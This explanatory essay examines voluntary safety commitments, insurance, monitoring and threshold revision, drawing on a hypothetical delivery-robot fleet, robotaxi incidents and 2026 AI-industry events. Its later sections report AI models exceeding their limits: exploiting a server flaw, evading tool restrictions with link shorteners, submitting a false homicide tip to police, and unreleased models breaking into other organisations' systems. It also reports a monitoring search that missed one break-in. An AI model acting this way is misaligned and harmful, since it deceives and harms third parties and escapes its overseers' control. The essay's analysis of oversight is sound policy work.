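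Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring measures such as multi-factor authentication. AI insurers could similarly test a customer's agent by attacking it before they cover it. He also argues that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its systems, would discourage excessive activity. A premium based only on fleet size would discourage a company from running too many robots, but it wouldn't give the company a reason to buy the brake.

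Abraham is more optimistic that AI insurance will exist. In May 2026, he and Catherine Sharkey argued that fears about insurability would prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market is likely to develop. This is consistent with his doubts about safety, because an insurer can profit from insuring a dangerous fleet if the premium is high enough.

### What buyers can ask for

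Customers can demand more safety than the law or an insurer does. Suppose a supermarket chain brings the delivery company $2 million a year in profit. If the chain requires robots with two brakes, the delivery company will spend $1.5 million to keep the contract. The chain could also require incident reports, independent tests after every software update and the right to suspend deliveries. Businesses routinely refuse suppliers that can't prove they have insurance, so suppliers may have to meet insurers' conditions that they would otherwise ignore.

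A buyer needs alternatives to bargain like this, and buyers of frontier models have few. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A company that paid $100,000 in that period and lost $5 million when an agent deleted its records could recover at most 2% of the loss. According to CSIS, even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers. Several developers promise to cover intellectual-property claims against their customers, which suggests they will take on some risks to win business.

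Buyers also demand protection mainly from harms they would suffer themselves. The supermarket cares about late deliveries and its reputation, while the pedestrians the robots might hit are not parties to the contract. The supermarket may still ask for the second brake if it fears lawsuits or bad publicity, but its demands may not match the risk to residents.

The Pentagon, as a customer, wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic sought assurances that the government wouldn't use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

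The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

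An elected government has a better claim than a software company to decide how its armed forces fight. But a purchasing decision involves much less public debate than a law, and the people the government might watch or target aren't parties to the contract. The dispute also shows other developers that they can lose a very large customer by keeping a limit on use, and that the customer may then buy from a rival that has dropped the limit.

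## Deciding whether to act before the law requires it

The delivery-robot company can fit its second brake even if no law, insurer or customer requires one. The most direct reason to do so is to prevent deaths while the council decides whether to require it. If a rule takes three years to arrive, fitting the brake now would prevent 0.6 expected deaths.

Acting early can also reduce the company's liability, because the company has fewer victims to compensate and jurors are less likely to call it careless if it took a precaution its rivals left out. The change is cheaper before production, when the brake might cost $0.7 million a year instead of $1.5 million.

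Companies that volunteer early may also get a say in later rules. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies went to the White House to review a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish it, so only a select group of companies would know the details. The law firm Skadden had already advised in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the framework could become a foundation for fuller federal oversight (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. They had reason to be, since large companies can recommend requirements that they already meet and that smaller ones would struggle to afford.

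### Reasons to wait

The company pays for the second brake immediately, but most of the benefit goes to pedestrians, and rivals may not add one. A company that pays in full for every death spends $3.5 million a year on the second brake and its remaining claims. A one-brake rival with $5 million in assets expects to pay only $2 million a year in claims, so it can charge customers less. If that rival had to pay in full, it would owe $4 million a year and lose its advantage.

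Losing business to such a rival also reduces the number of lives saved. If half the deliveries moved to one-brake robots, the city would have 0.3 expected deaths a year instead of 0.2, which is still fewer than the 0.4 it had before.

Early work can also be wasted if the eventual rule differs from what the company expected. The council might require a different type of brake, or none. Some companies hurried to prepare stand-alone high-risk systems for the EU AI Act's August 2026 deadline, which legislators then moved to December 2027.

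A more general objection is that voluntary promises can delay binding law. If the largest companies seem to behave well, legislators may turn to other problems and leave careless companies unregulated. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks this has happened with AI. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he believes that if developers had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, the race between them might not have escalated.

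### The second brake over three years

Suppose the company will run its fleet for at least three years, and any new rule would take effect at the end of the third year. Fitting a second brake now costs $4.5 million over those three years. If the company waits and the council then requires one, the retrofit will cost $6 million.

A company that owes $10 million for each death saves $6 million in claims by preventing 0.6 deaths. It should fit the brake even if it is certain that no rule will come. A company with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million per death, so it saves only $3 million. Its choice depends on *p*, the probability of a rule. In millions of dollars, acting early pays if:

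3 + 6*p* > 4.5, so *p* > 25%

| Company | Saved in claims | Expected saving on a retrofit | Total saving | Worth $4.5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully liable, no rule expected | $6 million | None | $6 million | Yes |
| $5 million in assets, rule 50% likely | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million | Yes |
| $5 million in assets, rule 10% likely | $3 million | $0.6 million | $3.6 million | No |

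The result in the middle row depends on the company's chosen brake meeting the rule. If the chance of that were only 50%, the expected saving on the retrofit would fall to $1.5 million and the company would break even. The company might also close down instead of paying for a retrofit. It would then lose at most its $5 million in assets, and the probability at which it should act would rise from 25% to 30%.

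The poorer company could also try to make the rule less likely. If the rule is 50% likely, the company's cheapest course is to fit the brake, at a total cost of $7.5 million over three years, including $3 million for the deaths that still occur. If the rule is 10% likely, its cheapest course is to wait, at an expected cost of $6.6 million. It could therefore gain by spending up to $0.9 million on lobbying that reduced the likelihood from 50% to 10%. A voluntary safety pledge that persuaded the council to drop the rule would have the same effect and might cost almost nothing.

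### Dams and chemical plants

American dam owners faced little federal pressure to act until dams had failed and killed people. In February 1972 a coal company's waste dam collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, and killed 125 people. That August, Congress passed the National Dam Inspection Act, which authorised the Army Corps of Engineers to inspect dams across the country. But the government didn't fund a full inspection programme for years. The federal government's Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976, killing 11 people, and Georgia's Kelly Barnes Dam failed in November 1977, killing 39. President Carter then ordered the inspections to begin. By 1981 the Corps had examined nearly 9,000 non-federal dams whose failure could endanger people downstream, and judged about a third unsafe.

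The history suggests that a company shouldn't treat the probability of a rule as fixed, because an accident can raise it suddenly. With one brake, the robots have a 70% chance of killing at least one person within three years. If the council would pass a rule only after a death, and then with a 50% chance, the probability of a rule would be 35%. That is high enough to justify fitting a second brake now for the company with $5 million in assets. Accidents at rival companies would raise the probability further.

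The American chemical industry organised itself before the law required it. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by the end of the decade the industry's trade association had introduced Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes. Members had to commit to the codes, but in its early years the programme did not require outside audits and had no explicit penalties.

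Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using data from thousands of American plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of similar plants. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

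Member companies differed in kind from non-members, so the programme may not have caused their slower improvement. But in a later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for such differences and found that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. One plausible explanation is that joining improved a company's reputation whether or not the company changed its plants. Peer review seems to have worked better among nuclear operators, who share the cost of accidents and have a federal regulator.

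### Amodei's "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that one careful company can make its competitors more careful, an effect he calls a race to the top. He writes that Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Anthropic also competes for staff, and when a recruit chooses it because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

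Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to build more powerful models as well as safer ones. He considers the safety standard at the "top" far too low to justify this. He also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to get hired, which could mislead other companies about what recruits value.

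The evidence for Amodei's theory is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Later that month, five other companies also promised outside audits or evaluations. That fits the theory, but the Hugging Face break-in had given all of them another reason to promise more. OpenAI had already slowed the release of its Astra model in August because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic was arguing that month that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

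Competitors can also take the business that a careful company refuses. Anthropic wouldn't drop its limits on military use in a dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the Pentagon moved to cut its use of Claude. Ordinary customers were more supportive, and Atlas Daily reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts. A careful company can win recruits and customers if they notice what it does, but they are less likely to notice a decision to train a model more slowly.

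### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can remove confidential information from what METR publishes.

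METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic, using its power to redact for the first time, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing them could make the race worse, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

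Inside access can still reveal things that the public would otherwise miss. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the true speed-up was more than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

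However, METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave. METR's access helps outsiders learn whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but Anthropic still decides what to do about the findings.

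### Fourteen days, or six weeks

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step. He would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let a qualified agency extend it.

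The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer grossly inadequate. He supposes that after six more generations of models, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would then delay a catastrophe by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome, or preferably avoid it, whatever its competitors do.

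Häggström acknowledges that the figure of six generations is a guess, but his criticism also holds up by Amodei's own measure. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. On Häggström's assumptions, the legal wait that Amodei proposes would add roughly that much time, 360 to 540 days, but Anthropic's voluntary wait adds less than three months.

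Waiting those same 84 days would put a company acting alone at a serious disadvantage, because the leading American developers are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart. This is a good argument for requiring the longer wait of every developer by law, but a weaker one against a company adopting it alone, since the 14-day rule covers only research on capabilities. Its wording does not prohibit Anthropic from using the new model for safety research or selling it to customers.

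Anthropic has also taken a bigger step by delaying the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company was not responding to a security incident. The delay is at least three times as long as one of the new waiting periods, and it postpones the whole model.

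### What the White House accord binds companies to do

On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
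- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

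Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no date by which to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31 and publish nothing. Each company also chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The accord's four layers include no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, so an auditor could confirm that the controls work as designed even if the company had designed them to allow far too much risk.

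It is less clear whether the accord will delay binding law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as making self-regulation Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Congress has kept working on AI bills since the signing, though the accord gives opponents of those bills an alternative to point to.

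### What employees told Axios

Some of the people who build these models doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

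Two dozen unnamed sources can't show what most employees think, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But these sources know the unreleased models far better than outsiders do. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) in September said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

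OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Staff at both companies have discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. A threshold that applies only at release would not have applied to those models.

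Ignoring such warnings may also weaken a company's defence in court. On the day of the accord, according to Basu, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings. That was months before OpenAI's models first broke into other organisations' systems. If a later incident led to a lawsuit, records of such warnings would help the victims show that the company could have foreseen the harm.

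### Telling a commitment from a gesture

A customer, investor or legislator can test a voluntary commitment by asking these questions:

1. What does it cost the company? A promise to do what the company would have done anyway changes nothing.
2. Who checks it, who pays them, and what can they publish?
3. Who can revoke it, and would anyone else find out?

| Step | Cost | Who checks | Who can revoke it |
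|---|---|---|---|
| Second brake on every robot | $4.5 million over three years | Anyone who can inspect a robot | The company |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks in a close race | METR could, if its access extends to training schedules | Anthropic can end the delay, but can't recover the weeks lost |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks without its newest model in capabilities research | METR could, if its access extends to how staff use the model | Anthropic |
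| Embedded evaluators | Access to secrets and the risk of embarrassing findings | Readers of METR's reports, apart from redactions | Anthropic |
| White House accord | An internal team, an auditor and a board committee | An auditor that each company hires | Each signatory |

By these tests, the training delay is the most convincing of the AI companies' steps, because Anthropic has already paid for much of it. The accord is the least convincing so far, though a signatory could improve on it by publishing its auditor's full findings.

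All the AI commitments do little to stop companies from revoking them. Anthropic rewrote its safety pledge in February 2026, and Atlas Daily reported that the company would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI. Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed a model. The second decision was more cautious, but the company was free to make either.

A company can give up some of that freedom. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, the state could fine it up to $1 million for breaking the promise. Anthropic could still amend the framework, but would have to publish the change and explain it. A company could also write the promise into its contracts with customers, who could then sue if it broke the promise.

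A company goes further by supporting a law that would impose the same duty on everyone, because under that law it could no longer drop the precaution when a competitor did. Amodei now argues that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the bill Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden state laws. The company's next draft will show whether its position has changed. The delivery company could do the same on a smaller scale by asking the council to make two brakes a condition of every operating permit. If the council agreed, the company could not remove its own brakes to save money, and its rivals would have to buy them too.

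## Checking and revising the threshold after deployment

Suppose the council licenses the two-brake fleet on condition that it causes no more than 0.3 deaths a year, the same rate as the couriers. Ten years without a death would be strong evidence that the fleet meets the limit, but the council can't wait that long, so it has to monitor the robots while they operate. The council and the company should agree on the rules for this monitored operation before launch. After a death, the company will want to keep operating, and any rule written then will look like a verdict on that accident.

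| Event | Who receives the data | What it triggers | Who may lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death, whoever was at fault | Council, same day | A review of the cause | No restriction unless the review finds a fault |
| Two deaths in a calendar year | Council, same day | The whole fleet stops | Council, after outside reviewers test the repair |
| 24 near misses in a quarter | Council, within a week | A review, with lower speeds until it ends | Council's reviewers |
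| A robot fails to notice a white cane or wheelchair | Council, within a week | Robots keep off narrow pavements | Council's reviewers |
| A late or incomplete report | Council | The whole fleet stops | Council |

Deaths count whoever was at fault, as they do in the couriers' figure.

### Why two deaths justify a halt

If the fleet's true rate were exactly 0.3 deaths a year, the Poisson distribution would give a 74% chance of no deaths in a year and a 22% chance of one. The remainder is the chance of two or more:

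1 − e^(−0.3) × (1 + 0.3) ≈ 3.7%

A fleet that only just meets the limit would trigger a needless halt about once in 27 years. Halting after a single death would stop the same fleet in roughly one year in four, so one death leads only to a review.

The probability that the fleet is safe also depends on how confident the council was beforehand, so it is not the 3.7%. In the earlier case, the robots were either good, at 0.1 deaths a year, or bad, at one a year, and the safety case justified 90% confidence that they were good. After two or more deaths in a year, the council should be about 86% confident that they are bad.

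Under a calendar-year rule, the fleet could kill one person in December and another in January without triggering a halt. The council could close that gap by counting deaths over any twelve-month period, but a fleet exactly at the limit would then have a 46% chance of at least one needless halt in ten years, up from 31%. That increase is probably worth accepting if a halt lasts a few weeks, but less so if it lasts a year.

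### Watching near misses

The two-death rule rarely stops a good fleet, but it is also slow to catch a bad one.

| True deaths a year | Chance of two or more in a year |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 12% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 80% |

A fleet more than three times as deadly as the limit allows would not be halted in an average year. Near misses, defined here as a robot passing within half a metre of a pedestrian at more than walking pace, are common enough to reveal a problem sooner. Suppose the safety case predicts one death for every 200 near misses. At the limit, the company should record about 15 near misses a quarter, or about 30 if the danger doubled. Suppose also that 24 near misses in a quarter trigger a review. A fleet at the limit would then have a needless review in about 2% of quarters, but the company would detect a doubling within one quarter 89% of the time.

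The ratio of 200 to one is an estimate, and a software update could change it. Robots that drove faster but were better at steering round people might have fewer near misses yet kill a larger share of the people they hit. A rise in near misses is therefore a good reason to start a review, but a halt should not end just because near misses have fallen. The company also has an incentive to define near misses narrowly, so the council should set the definition and check a random sample of the robots' sensor logs.

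A restriction can be limited to the situation that caused the problem. In 2026, after problems around construction zones, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and addressed the causes. Its Safety Board then decided on 8 June to conduct a recall, according to a filing with NHTSA (2026). A partial halt costs less than a full one, so a company will order it more readily, but Waymo's own committee set the terms for lifting this one.

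### What Cruise left out

American robotaxi companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The UN rules on automated driving also include in-service reporting, but reporting requirements help only if the reports are complete.

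On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

By the time Cruise met regulators the next day, about a hundred of its employees knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play a video of the crash, sometimes over a bad connection, without pointing out what happened after the first stop. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

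Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, so these sums were small, and losing the permits hurt the company far more. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

A rule that counted only deaths would have missed this crash, and under a rule based on who caused the first impact, the human driver would have been at fault. Two agencies discovered the omission by comparing what they knew. The council could get the same protection by receiving sensor logs directly from the robots instead of waiting for the company's summary. Britain plans to have independent inspectors investigate individual incidents, in addition to assessing the whole fleet each year. The law firm Stewarts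 has proposed a public docket of documents for these investigations, so that injured people and bereaved families can follow them.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software release on 20 August 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, the release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car would stop for a bus, calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

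Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, but engineers identified the fault only in October, after such events had become more frequent. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA (2025) thought similar incidents had probably happened already, because the cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

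Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A careful and competent driver never passes a stopped school bus, but human drivers often do, so Waymo might look acceptable compared with the average driver.

Officials in Austin already doubted that Waymo's software update had stopped its vehicles from illegally passing school buses. The Washington Times reported that five of the 19 incidents recorded by the school district happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. Waymo thought its changes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reported, and the National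 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had opened its own inquiry.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin. A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to the car's query about whether the bus had active signals, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus and nobody crashed. Fixing the August software fault couldn't have prevented the assistant's mistake. A halt should therefore depend on how often the dangerous event happens, whatever causes it, because a trigger tied to one known fault would have stopped applying after the update.

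In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is worrying, but the update may still have helped, because the fault was widespread for only about two months before it and NHTSA had much longer to collect incidents afterwards. A rate per mile would be more informative, but the total number of incidents isn't public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

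Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is some evidence of improvement, although schools close in summer and a citation requires someone to record the violation. The query is still open. If Waymo had agreed beforehand that, after a set number of violations, its cars would avoid schools at the start and end of the school day until an outsider had confirmed the repair, parents wouldn't have had to rely on the company's confidence in its own update.

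### The false police tip

Software agents leave detailed records, but developers may not find the important ones in time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, disclosed that the company's Claude models had acted in unintended ways on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got round restrictions on data and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool.

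In one test, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

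Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the department hadn't known about the tip, which was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The practical harm was small, partly because the spam label happened to stop the tip.

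A more serious case had gone unnoticed for longer. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for break-ins by its models and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Preparing for the outside review had exposed the break-in before METR reviewed anything.

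After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This halt has a condition for restarting, and OpenAI had no such rule when its staff let a test continue after an alert in June. But Anthropic wrote the condition after the incidents and will itself judge whether it has been met. A measurable condition would be better. For example, outsiders could plant 100 forbidden actions in test logs and require the monitoring to find at least 95 within a day.

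### When developers rewrite their own thresholds

Suppose two pedestrians die in the robots' first year, and the company asks the council to raise the limit from 0.3 deaths a year to 0.6. At the new limit, two or more deaths in a year would have a 12% probability, so the council could attribute them to bad luck and let the fleet keep running, even though the robots were no safer. Frontier developers can make this kind of change without asking anyone, because they write their own safety frameworks.

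In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting autonomously. Both companies later loosened parts of these commitments.

| Revision | Main change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
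| Anthropic, October 2024 | Regular evaluations at least every six months instead of every three | Rushed tests are less reliable |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Its own model would then add little risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is no longer a tracked category | Usage rules and other policies suit it better |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | The risk would already have changed |
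| Anthropic, February 2026 | No promise to stop training whatever rivals do | A lone pause would let less careful developers set the pace |

Anthropic's clause about rivals could apply before a rival had released anything, if the rival was about to cross a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's clause requires a release. OpenAI also said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

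OpenAI's conditions are stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. It would have to judge a competitor's safeguards from outside while losing customers to that competitor, which would give it a strong incentive to find those safeguards weak.

### Telling a revision from a retreat

New evidence about the danger is a good reason to raise or lower a threshold. If the couriers bought safer vans and caused only 0.2 deaths a year, a limit meant to match them should fall to 0.2. Anthropic's reasons in 2026 were mixed by this standard. It said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, which is evidence that the old thresholds weren't working well. Its other reasons were that governments had been slow to act and that rivals would carry on. Those facts make the promise harder to keep without making the models less dangerous.

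Anthropic can fairly reply that a company should openly replace a promise it no longer intends to keep. The 2026 version also introduced regular public risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine. Still, the old promise was most valuable in the situation Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping it.

Advance notice shows whether a company is changing a rule on its merits or to get a product past it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. The change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. It may have been sensible, since such theft is very hard to prevent, but critics had no time to object before it mattered. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification, and that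 when companies publish no log of their changes, outsiders struggle to tell whether they are adapting their commitments or backing away from them.

It also matters who approves changes to the threshold. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. That is better than leaving the decision to executives, but consultation doesn't let the Trust block a change. Most companies have weaker checks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%.

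Britain's nuclear regulator had no new evidence of harm when it proposed to relax its lower level for radiation dose, but it consulted on a draft first and doesn't profit from the plants it regulates. The council could use the robots' operating permit to require the company to publish any proposed change, with its evidence, 90 days ahead. The council would decide independently whether to accept the change. A new limit would apply only to later deaths, so the company could not use it to end a halt already in force.
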